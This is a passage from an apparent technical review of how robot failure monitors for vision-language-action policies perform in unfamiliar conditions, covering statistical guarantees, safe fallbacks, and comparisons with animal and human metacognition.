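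The cause is partly the threshold, which they set at the 95th percentile of per-step scores. One step in 20 can exceed that threshold, so a run of hundreds of steps will produce several warnings. They counted the warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so the count is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The warnings were short, covering only 2.6% of steps, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.972 interrupted normal runs about three times each on average.

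### Noticing a change or predicting a failure

A monitor can appear to predict failures when it only detects the disturbance that causes them. In Mahato and Ren's 200 normal and covered runs, a detector that raises an alarm whenever it finds a black rectangle in the image would catch 83 of the 126 failures and raise false alarms in 17 of the 74 successful runs. Its AUROC would be about 0.71, although it could not predict which covered runs would fail. Mahato and Ren avoided this problem in their main test by comparing steps within failed runs, all of which had the rectangle.

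Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, measured the two abilities separately. They ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks with seven kinds of change: background, camera position, instruction wording, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting position. Of the 1,400 altered runs, 751 succeeded. If every alarm from a perfect detector of altered conditions were treated as a prediction of failure, more than half of those predictions would be wrong.

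VLA-Scope first uses the initial image and instruction to detect whether and how conditions have changed. A second model then predicts failure from the kind of change, the movements so far and the policy's hidden states. Each test task was absent from training. VLA-Scope recognised altered conditions with an AUROC of 0.945 and predicted which altered runs would fail with an AUROC of 0.850 after 60 movements. Without the hidden states, the failure prediction scored 0.791.

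So the second model could predict failures better than the presence of a change alone would allow, and it could do so on new tasks. However, its training data had included all seven kinds of change. The first model also missed 15% of altered runs, including 39% of those with a new object layout. In use, VLA-Scope only scores runs it has flagged as altered, so it would give the missed runs no failure score. Zhu and colleagues measured failure prediction on every altered run, so the 0.850 does not reflect these missing scores.

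### Training monitors on altered runs

Developers can prepare a monitor for unfamiliar conditions by altering some of its training runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for SAFE, a monitor that predicts failure from a VLA's hidden states. They added irrelevant objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, then reran the policy because these changes could alter its movements. They used the altered runs to train the monitor and to set its threshold. To keep the training set varied, they rejected simulated runs whose hand movements closely matched those of a run they already had.

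The researchers compared this version, SAFECAST, with a SAFE monitor trained and calibrated only in familiar conditions. The tests on a real robot arm included clutter, new objects, different lighting, new tasks and new starting positions. The simulated tests used 2,406 altered runs per policy.

| Policy and setting | Always predicting failure, F1 | SAFE, F1 | SAFECAST, F1 | SAFE, ROC-AUC | SAFECAST, ROC-AUC |
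|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

ROC-AUC is normally another name for AUROC, but here 0.5 does not mean guessing. Rajaprakash and colleagues set thresholds for allowed false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, measured the actual hit rate and false-alarm rate at each, and took the area under that part of the curve. Always predicting failure gives the same point at every setting, so it has no area and scores 0. If the actual false-alarm rates matched the allowed ones, guessing would score 0.40 and a perfect monitor 0.80:

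$$\int_{0.1}^{0.9} x\,dx = 0.40, \qquad \int_{0.1}^{0.9} 1\,dx = 0.80$$

In altered conditions the rates don't match, so the chance level differs from monitor to monitor. SAFE's 0.26 on the real arm therefore doesn't prove that it was worse than guessing. For the same reason, this ROC-AUC can be higher just because the thresholds cover a wider range of false-alarm rates, even if the monitor's scores are no better. In the π0 simulation, setting the thresholds with altered runs raised it from 0.33 to 0.44, whereas an ordinary AUROC would have stayed the same because the trained monitor hadn't changed.

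F1 ignores successful runs in which the monitor correctly raises no alarm, so a rule that always predicts failure scores well when failures are common. For π0 on the real arm, that rule scores 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the runs failed. The rule is useless in practice, but a lower F1 on the same runs is little evidence that a monitor can predict failures.

The F1 scores in the table are averages over nine threshold settings, and the real π0 monitors were weak at all of them. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, SAFE's F1 was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30. At that setting, SAFE caught only about a tenth of the failures and SAFECAST about a fifth, unless their alarms were right less often than chance. Even at the loosest setting, their F1 scores were 0.59 and 0.67.

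Altered runs did help, since SAFECAST beat SAFE on both measures in all four settings. But the comparison has no scores for familiar conditions, so it doesn't show how much either monitor's performance dropped. The real π0 monitor also had only 44 ordinary runs and 32 altered ones to train on, so its poor results may be due as much to the lack of data as to the new conditions.

Training the monitor on more kinds of altered runs did not reliably improve it. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried pools of runs with new lighting, table surfaces and sentence structures, but these generally did worse than runs with the original alterations, which were added objects and rewordings. The researchers warn that the monitor may still fail in conditions that its altered training runs don't cover.

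### Staying silent when a change is harmless

A good monitor should not react to changes that do not affect the task. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation for CheckVLA, which compares a forecast of the scene with what the camera then records. They made four kinds of small change, with 360 runs for each, and kept the threshold they had set in normal conditions. The table shows how often CheckVLA intervened in runs that would have succeeded without it.

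| Change | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Irrelevant change of background | 5.6% |
| Small camera jitter | 6.1% |
| Small displacement that corrects itself | 6.7% |
| Part of the image briefly covered | 7.4% |

The average over the four changes was 6.5%, a modest rise. The interventions also did little harm, because CheckVLA only revises the robot's plan. They caused failure in 1.2% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

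This low rate of unnecessary interventions depended on how CheckVLA was trained. Liu and colleagues trained it on examples of harmless changes as well as failures, though those examples lacked at least two kinds of harmless change that appeared in the test. When they trained it without any harmless examples, unnecessary interventions rose to 14.8%. The share of failures that received timely alarms rose only from 77.9% to 79.0%, so including the harmless examples barely reduced detection.

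The changes were deliberately mild. Without CheckVLA, the policy still succeeded in 97% of the altered runs, whereas Mahato and Ren's rectangle made most runs fail. The test shows that small visual changes don't necessarily cause many false alarms, but not what would happen in a very different kitchen that the robot could still handle.

Liu and colleagues also left one type of harmful disturbance at a time out of CheckVLA's training, and it became moderately worse at detecting the missing type. The types were knocks to an object or to the robot's base, brief offsets in the arm's joints, and objects moved to a new place. CheckVLA raised timely alarms for 69% to 71% of failures of the missing type, down from 76% to 80% when its training included that type. False alarms in normal runs stayed near 5%.

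### New tasks affect thresholds more than rankings

On new tasks, monitors often still give failures higher risk scores than successes, but their alarm thresholds become unreliable. SAFE, for instance, distinguished failures from successes almost as well on unseen simulated tasks as on familiar ones, but its thresholds often failed to keep false alarms within the chosen limit.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in several monitors. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, also reads hidden states, but it learns from the part of a failed run before the failure instead of the whole run. The researchers choose a threshold meant to limit false alarms and catch a minimum share of failures in time. On familiar tasks, both targets held every time the method certified a threshold. On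 unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for the other monitors. The paper makes the same claim for missed failures in its abstract, but only for false alarms in its list of contributions.

This is a large improvement, but an operator can't rely on a limit that fails in at least one case out of seven. A robot facing a new task also has no recorded runs of that task to use in correcting the threshold. When Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on unseen tasks, they set its threshold using other runs of those tasks, and it still did only slightly better than a useless monitor.

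### Which results show transfer?

A result shows transfer only to the extent that the test contained something the monitor had not met in training.

| Test | New in the test | Familiar from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on covered images | Little beyond a repeat of each run | Tasks, starting states and disturbance |
| Probe on camera jitter | Disturbance | Tasks and starting states |
| VLA-Scope | Tasks | All seven kinds of change |
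| SAFECAST, real arm | Some objects, tasks and starting positions | Clutter and reworded instructions |
| CheckVLA with a disturbance left out | Type of disturbance | Other disturbances and harmless changes |
| VLA-TuG on unseen tasks | Tasks | The policies it monitors |
| ReAP on another policy | Policy | Simulated household tasks |

The 0.972 could come entirely from recognising the test conditions. CheckVLA provides the strongest evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar disturbance because it fixed the false-alarm target and checked it, but its results come only from simulation. VLA-Scope and VLA-TuG show some transfer to new tasks. SAFECAST's average scores don't separate preparation for expected changes from transfer to unexpected ones.

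### What a fair test requires

Mahato and Ren write that their own experiment would have needed tasks chosen in advance, test runs with new starting states and random seeds, and people to check when each failure began. It would also have needed a threshold set from separate normal runs, counts of false alarms and missed failures, and measurements of how much time each warning leaves. They also recommend comparing the probe with a monitor that receives only the camera images, to find out whether hidden states add anything.

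A test of transfer also needs tasks and types of disturbance that were absent from training. It should report the same monitor's results in familiar conditions, so that readers can see how much it has degraded. Some of the changes should be harmless, because if they all cause failure, a monitor that only detects unusual images can appear to predict failure. Always predicting failure is a useful comparison because it would also score well in such a test, and it is easy to calculate.

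Evaluations should count false alarms per successful run and include enough runs to estimate the rate precisely. Five false alarms in 100 independent successful runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. At 2%, an operator might hardly notice the false alarms. At 11%, a robot that failed in 5% of its runs would produce about two false alarms for every correct one, even if its monitor caught every failure.

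## Can any method guarantee self-assessment in unfamiliar conditions?

No method can guarantee accurate self-assessment in every unfamiliar situation, because two situations can produce the same sensor data but different outcomes. Every guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old ones. When no such assumption is safe, a designer can still limit the harm from a wrong assessment.

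### Wet road and black ice

Suppose a delivery robot's sensors produce identical data on a wet road and on black ice. The robot can cross the wet road but will slide on the ice. A monitor calculates its score from the data, so the score is the same in both cases. If the score is above the alarm threshold, the monitor raises a false alarm on every wet road. If it is below, the monitor misses every patch of ice. Raising alarms at random would flag the same share of icy roads as wet ones. More training data or a larger network would not help.

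At best, the monitor can report how often such roads are icy. A failure probability of 1% is correct in October if 1% of them are icy then, but far too low in January if 30% are, even though the data from any one road look the same in both months.

Another sensor or a simple test can resolve some of these cases. A thermometer would rule out ice on a warm day, and gently testing the brakes would reveal a slippery surface. The argument then applies to whatever situations the robot still can't tell apart.

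Hidden causes also limit a monitor when the data are only partly ambiguous. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a robot observes a number $o$, but the outcome also depends on a hidden number $\epsilon$. Each is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. In one version, the robot fails when $o + \epsilon \ge 1$, which happens 12.5% of the time.

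The probability of failure is at most 50% for every observed $o$. A predictor that minimises its total errors therefore never raises an alarm and misses every failure, even with unlimited training data. Raising an alarm whenever $o$ is above 0.5 would catch 75% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of about 18%. Catching all failures would increase that rate to about 43%.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the outcomes

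A robot in a new building can record plenty of sensor data before anyone has labelled which runs succeeded. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that such data are not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy. Even if a developer knows exactly how inputs and correct labels, such as success or failure, were related in the old conditions, and how often each input occurs in the new ones, more than one accuracy is still possible. To determine the accuracy of any classifier, the developer needs assumptions that leave only one possible $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the input $x$ in the new conditions.

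An invented example shows how large the uncertainty can be. A robot fails in 20 of 100 runs in a familiar building. It moves jerkily in 16 of those failures and in 16 of the 80 successes. In a new building, it moves jerkily in half of its runs.

- **If jerky and smooth runs fail as often as before:** half of the jerky runs and about 6% of the smooth ones fail, so the overall failure rate is 28%.
- **If failed and successful runs look the same as before:** 80% of failures and 20% of successes are jerky, which is only possible if the failure rate is 50%.

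Statisticians call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. The unlabelled recordings fit both equally well. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

Garg and colleagues also developed a method that often works in practice. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples below it equals the classifier's known error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new examples as the share that fall below the same threshold. On standard image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the researchers' proof implies that it must fail for some shifts in the data. It also estimates average accuracy over many examples, so it can't predict whether the current run will fail.

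### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A robot could instead stop whenever its sensor data look unfamiliar. This would cause needless stops but might seem easier to guarantee. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether an algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable level as training data increase, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

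Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably not learnable in general when they overlap with familiar ones, as they do with black ice. In some cases, it isn't learnable even without overlap. It can be learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style from the familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar limits for AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the problem is not just where to set the threshold.

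*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. An algorithm can then accept inputs within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow.

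The assumption might hold for a warehouse robot that strays into a forest. It is much less plausible for a gradual change, such as fading daylight, and it fails completely for black ice.

### Correcting for a known shift

Conformal prediction keeps its chosen error rate if new cases are exchangeable with past ones. When the mix of conditions changes in a known way, a designer can correct for the change by giving some calibration runs more weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, summarise a method that Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. It weights each calibration run by how much more common its conditions have become:

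$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose 80 of 100 successful calibration runs took place in bright rooms and 20 in dim ones, but the proportions are reversed in a new building. Each bright run gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each dim run gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The 20 dim runs carry 80% of the total weight, so the threshold is only about as precise as one set from 31 equally weighted runs.

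Reweighting restores the guarantee only if successful runs in each kind of room produce the same scores as before. The designer must also know the weights or estimate them well, which is much harder for camera images than for two kinds of room. Finally, every condition the robot meets must have occurred during calibration, so reweighting can't account for complete darkness if no calibration run took place in it.

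### Limiting the damage from an unknown shift

Barber and colleagues also developed a method for shifts that the designer can't describe exactly. The designer fixes the weights in advance, giving more to calibration runs that probably resemble the new one. If the runs are independent, the false-alarm rate can exceed its chosen limit by at most

$$\frac{2\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of calibration run $i$, between 0 and 1, and $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of that run's score differs from the distribution of a new successful run's score. This measure, called total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

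Suppose a designer has 99 successful calibration runs and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The 49 recent runs match current conditions, and the 50 older ones have $d_i = 0.2$. With equal weights of 1, the bound is $2 \times 50 \times 0.2 / 100$, or 20 percentage points, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 30%. If the older runs get a weight of 0.1, the bound falls to 3.6 points.

Lower weights leave less data for setting the threshold. If every weight were zero, the bound would be zero too, but only because the monitor would never raise an alarm.

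Barber and colleagues tested prediction intervals on Australian electricity data that changed over time. Standard conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also suggests giving recent data more weight. Such weighting suits a robot whose wheels wear down slowly, but it doesn't help one that has just entered a new building, because even its latest calibration runs took place somewhere else.

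The bound also depends on distances that the designer usually doesn't know. If these distances are close to 1, the bound allows almost any false-alarm rate. It therefore shows that small shifts have a limited effect on that rate, but the designer can't use it to tell whether a particular shift is small.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the threshold as outcomes arrive. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the current threshold. After each case, the method applies the update

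$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the method made an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose a monitor should miss at most 10% of failures, with $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\alpha_t$ starting at 10%. If it misses a failure, $\alpha_t$ falls to $0.10 + 0.05 \times (0.10 - 1) = 0.055$, or 5.5%. With 19 failed calibration runs, the alarm threshold then drops from the second smallest peak score to the smallest, so the monitor raises alarms more readily. Each failure it catches raises $\alpha_t$ by half a percentage point, so it takes nine catches to return to 10%.

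Over a long sequence, the share of errors approaches the target even if conditions keep changing. This guarantee is stronger than those of the other conformal methods under unknown shifts, but it doesn't cover the first failure in a new place. The monitor also needs the outcome of each case. A robot that fails in 1% of runs takes about 1,000 runs to produce ten failures, and conditions may have changed again by then.

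Alarms make the labels even scarcer, because if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. The only certain failures are then those the monitor missed, and each of these makes the monitor more sensitive. Without alarms confirmed as correct to balance the misses, it would eventually raise an alarm on every run. Farid and colleagues avoided this problem in their drone tests by repeating each stopped flight without the failure predictor, which outside a laboratory would mean deliberately risking a crash.

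### Statistical bounds for new environments

Farid and colleagues used these flights to test a failure predictor with a guaranteed error rate in environments it had not seen. They ran the robot's policy in many simulated environments and trained a network to raise an alarm before each failure. Each environment counts as one example, even though it produces many similar images. The error for an environment is 1 if the predictor misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and 0 otherwise.

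The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new examples using the error on training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training environments,

$$\text{expected error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

KL measures how far training moved the predictor from a starting version chosen without using these environments. If training didn't move the predictor at all, the bound would be about 2.2 percentage points above the training error with 10,000 environments and a $\delta$ of 1%. This guarantee holds for nearly every training set, whereas the standard conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

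The researchers tested a drone avoiding obstacles and a robot arm grasping mugs. The table gives the results in simulation.

| Robot and setting | Failure rate of the policy | Guaranteed limit on prediction error | Measured prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
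| Arm, medium policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

The limits held and were fairly tight. However, a predictor that never raises an alarm has an error rate equal to the policy's failure rate, so a limit of 8.7% would be useless for a robot that fails in 5% of runs. Farid and colleagues also derived separate limits for missed failures and false alarms, which avoid this problem but require enough examples of the rarer outcome.

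In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 failures and raised three false alarms. Eleven failures are too few to rule out a miss rate of about 20%.

The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, so it covers a new arrangement of randomly placed obstacles but not a forest or a glass wall. Even the real flights stayed close to the simulation, because the predictor received artificial depth images that the researchers generated from motion-capture data on the obstacles' positions. The flights therefore did not test the predictor on a real camera's errors.

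### Can a second model check the first?

A monitor can fail too, so it seems natural to monitor the monitor. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to estimate whether a robot's first self-assessment is correct. The first model was assumption-alignment tracking, which predicts success from checks of the assumptions built into the robot's software. The second model uses four inputs:

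- how far the current check results are from the most similar past ones
- the probability that the first model assigns to its own prediction
- the cost so far, such as time, as a share of the predicted total
- how much of the task the robot has completed

They tested it on a simulated robot driving to a charger and a real robot arm arranging blocks. They also gave the first model the extra data that the second was trained on.

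| Model | AUROC, driving | Calibration error, driving | AUROC, blocks | Calibration error, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The two AUROCs are not directly comparable because the first model's measures how well it separates successes from failures, while the second's measures how well it separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The second model's probabilities were much better calibrated, but on the driving task, rescaling the first model's probabilities with a standard method gave equally good calibration. Cao and colleagues left open how best to combine the two models' outputs. They also reported no separate test in conditions new to both models, so the results don't show that the second model would detect the first model's failures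 in an unfamiliar place.

A second model can correct errors that follow a pattern, such as poor predictions early in a task. If it uses the same sensor data as the first, it can't tell wet road from black ice, because its inputs would be the same in both cases, and adding more models would not help. A useful check needs new information, such as another sensor, a person's observation or the result of a cautious test movement.

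### Staying safe when the monitor is wrong

Engineers can make safety depend less on the monitor by restricting where the robot works and giving it a safe fallback. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated motorway driving, limits the roads on which the system may operate and requires the car to stop if the driver doesn't take over.

Farid and colleagues' drone also had a fallback, which was to stop and land. This made false alarms fairly harmless, but the drone still depended on the predictor to catch real failures. It took about half a second to stop, so the alarm had to come at least ten images before a collision.

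A limit that always applies can also protect against missed failures. Suppose the delivery robot can see two metres ahead and can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road but only 1 m/s² on ice. Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed from which it can stop within the distance it sees is

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times \text{braking rate} \times \text{distance}}$$

This gives 4 metres per second on the wet road and 2 on ice. If the robot never exceeds 2 metres per second on a surface that could be either, it can stop in time without telling them apart, but it drives every wet road at half the speed it could safely use. Similarly, a force limit on a robot arm reduces the harm from a wrong movement whether or not the monitor detects the error.

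These protections also depend on assumptions. The speed limit fails if the ice is more slippery than the designer expected or the road is steep. Restricting a robot to certain conditions works only if someone can tell when those conditions no longer hold. A map or weather forecast can help, but if the robot has to decide from its own sensors, it faces the original detection problem.

Some situations also have no safe fallback. A drone over water has nowhere to land, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through a stitch may leave the patient in danger. Stopping can be safe for one robot but harmful when many stop at once, as when Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut. Limits on speed or force don't prevent a robot from delivering the wrong medicine.

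## How do humans and animals judge their own uncertainty, and how do robots compare?

People and some animals can often tell when they are likely to be wrong, although researchers disagree about how animals do it. This ability is part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A robot monitor could pass many of the tests that researchers use on animals. But robot studies use different tasks and scores from studies of animals and people, so they don't show whether a robot judges itself better or worse than a monkey or a person.

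### The opt-out experiment

Animals can't describe their uncertainty, so researchers infer it from their choices. In an opt-out experiment, the animal can take a test for a large reward or decline it for a smaller, certain one. On some trials, it must take the test. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in Animals*, trace the usual criteria for judging these experiments to a 1999 paper by Inman and Shettleworth. An animal that monitors its uncertainty should decline more often as the tests get harder. It should also be more accurate on tests it chooses than on compulsory ones, which include some it would have declined.

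Smith and colleagues (1995) published the first such experiment, with one bottlenose dolphin. Hampton (2009) describes it in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely used this paddle for low tones but used it more as the tone approached 2,100 hertz, where mistakes were most common.

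Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested whether monkeys can judge their own memory. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a test in which it had to find that picture among others. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts. A third of the tests were compulsory. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the compulsory ones, and they declined more often after longer delays, which ranged from 12.5 to 200 seconds. On some trials, Hampton showed no picture at all, and the monkeys declined most of those tests.

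Foote and Crystal (2007) had rats judge whether a noise lasting two to eight seconds was short or long. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining the test earned three. The rats declined difficult tests more often, and their accuracy fell more steeply with difficulty when they could not decline. However, the rewards gave them little reason to decline, because a rat that guessed would be right half the time and average three pellets, the same as the reward for declining.

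Other experiments let the animal look for missing information. Call and Carpenter (2001) hid food in one of several tubes, sometimes while the animal watched. Chimpanzees and orangutans tended to look into the tubes only when they had not seen where the food went. The evidence for rats is mixed. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023), rats looked behind them more often when the task required information that was there. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* (2023) found no such behaviour in a pilot study of four rats.

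### Learning which tests pay badly

The dolphin may have learned that tones near 2,100 hertz seldom lead to a reward, which it could do without monitoring its own uncertainty. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued more generally in 2008 that animals' beliefs about the world can explain the experimental results without any beliefs about their own minds. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the responses that precede them, can explain why monkeys avoid difficult trials.

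Smith, Beran and colleagues showed in 2008 that an even simpler model can meet both of the usual criteria. In this model, the option to decline has a constant, fairly low attractiveness. The animal compares this with the strength of each other possible response and picks the option with the highest value. Crystal and Foote apply the model to memory. Suppose the strength of a memory after $t$ seconds is $e^{-t/60}$ and the attractiveness of declining is 0.3.

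| Delay | Memory strength | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 s | 0.81 | Take the test |
| 25 s | 0.66 | Take the test |
| 50 s | 0.43 | Take the test |
| 100 s | 0.19 | Decline |
| 200 s | 0.04 | Decline |

Real memories also vary in strength from trial to trial. After a 100-second delay, the animal would take the test only when its memory was unusually strong, so it would be more accurate on tests it chose than on compulsory ones. If it saw no picture, it would have only a very weak memory from an earlier trial and would decline. Crystal and Foote accept that the model explains their own rat data and argue that it can also explain Hampton's monkey data.

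The disagreement is partly about how to define metacognition. The strength of a memory is internal to the animal and helps predict whether its answer will be right. But for Crystal and Foote, metacognition requires a second representation, about the memory itself, so using the memory's strength isn't enough.

### Do the controls rule out simpler explanations?

**Transfer to new stimuli** counts against the idea that animals memorise which stimuli lead to poor rewards. Hampton used new pictures every day, and in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011), six monkeys continued to use the decline option appropriately in new test conditions. Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet tokens on each answer before learning whether it was right, and the monkeys' betting transferred from perception tests to a memory test. But slow answers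 were more often wrong and more often followed by small bets, so the monkeys could have used their hesitation as a cue. Transfer also doesn't rule out the constant-attractiveness model, because that model doesn't depend on particular stimuli.

**Delayed feedback** makes it harder to learn which stimuli lead to rewards. In a 2006 experiment, Smith and colleagues gave monkeys feedback only after every four trials, with all the rewards first and then a 20-second penalty for each mistake. One monkey still declined mainly the hardest trials. Crystal and Foote reply that the monkeys had previously earned rewards for the same joystick movement, and that declining still saved time. On average, a guess would earn half a pellet and add ten seconds of penalties. Couchman and colleagues reported similar results with delayed feedback in 2010, which Le Pelley's model was designed to explain.

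**Choosing before the test appears** rules out the possibility that an animal facing a test it can't answer declines only because no other response is strong enough to compete with the decline button. Hampton's monkeys had to choose this way, and in his 2009 review he tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation for their behaviour. But a weak memory is already weak before the test appears, so this control doesn't exclude the constant-attractiveness model either.

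*Neural Correlates, Computation and Behavioural Impact of Decision Confidence* (Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues, 2008) found stronger evidence that animals use more than the identity of the stimulus to judge their own uncertainty. Rats smelled a mixture of two odours, chose a side according to which odour was stronger, and waited for a reward. They were willing to wait longer when they were more likely to be right. The activity of many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex matched a model of confidence and was hard to explain by learned links between odours and rewards.

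The model bases confidence on how far the perceived mixture is from the 50% boundary. Suppose a mixture contains 60% of odour A. If it smells like 70%, the rat correctly chooses A, and the perceived mixture is 20 points from the boundary. If it smells like 48%, the rat chooses B by mistake, but the perceived mixture is two points from the boundary. The same mixture can therefore produce high confidence after a correct choice and low confidence after an error. This calculation doesn't require the rat to reflect on its own mind. There is therefore stronger evidence that some animals use an internal signal of their chance of being right than that they think about that signal.

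### Giving a robot the same test

A robot with a monitor trained on failure labels could easily meet both opt-out criteria. Suppose the robot would fail in 200 of 1,000 runs if it attempted them all, and before each run its monitor flags 64% of the runs that would fail and 5% of those that would succeed. If the robot declines the flagged runs, it attempts 832 and succeeds in 760, or 91%, compared with 80% when it has to attempt every run. It will also decline more often in difficult conditions if the monitor works there.

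The sceptics' explanation of the animal results is true of this robot by design, because its developers trained the monitor to associate certain inputs with failure. Passing the test would show that the monitor is useful, but not that the robot has any further knowledge of itself.

Hampton's 2009 review distinguishes private from public sources of self-assessment. A person who checks whether they remember a book title uses private information. Someone who expects they can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology relies on public information, so a friend could make the same judgement. A monitor that receives only camera images uses public information in this sense. A classifier that reads a policy's hidden states may also have private information.

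A sharper test would change the robot's ability without changing the scene, much as Hampton removed the monkey's memory by showing no picture. Researchers could replace the policy with a poorly trained copy and record the monitor's score before the robot moves. A monitor that receives only the camera image would give the same score for both policies. One that receives the policy's hidden states could give a different score, though it might not classify the new policy's states as a sign of failure. Cao and colleagues' wheeled robot did badly on a similar test, in which they damaged its steering.

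### How well do people judge themselves?

People tend to be most overconfident on hard tasks, and they are often underconfident on easy ones. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Participants were right about 53% of the time, but their average confidence was about 68%. Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that part of this pattern comes from the confidence scale, which usually runs from 50% to 100% when there are two possible answers. Any random error in stated confidence makes it too high when the true chance of being right is 50%, and too low when the true chance is 100%.

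People and animals can also base their confidence on a misleading cue. In *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, Beran and Friedlein describe a 2008 experiment in which people thought they had learned words in large print better than words in small print, although they remembered both equally well. In a 2017 experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, rhesus macaques similarly bet more on their memory of items that were easier to see. Human and animal self-assessment is therefore an imperfect standard for robots.

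*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) compared people's test scores with their estimates of how they ranked. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Those in the top quarter tended to rank themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning concluded that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to recognise their mistakes.

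The statistical objection is that the same pattern can appear even if skill has no effect on self-knowledge. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. People in the bottom quarter have an average rank of 12.5, so they overestimate themselves by an average of 52.5 points, while people in the top quarter, whose average rank is 87.5, underestimate themselves by 22.5. Random errors in the estimates and test scores have a similar effect, because people with extreme scores then tend to give less extreme estimates.

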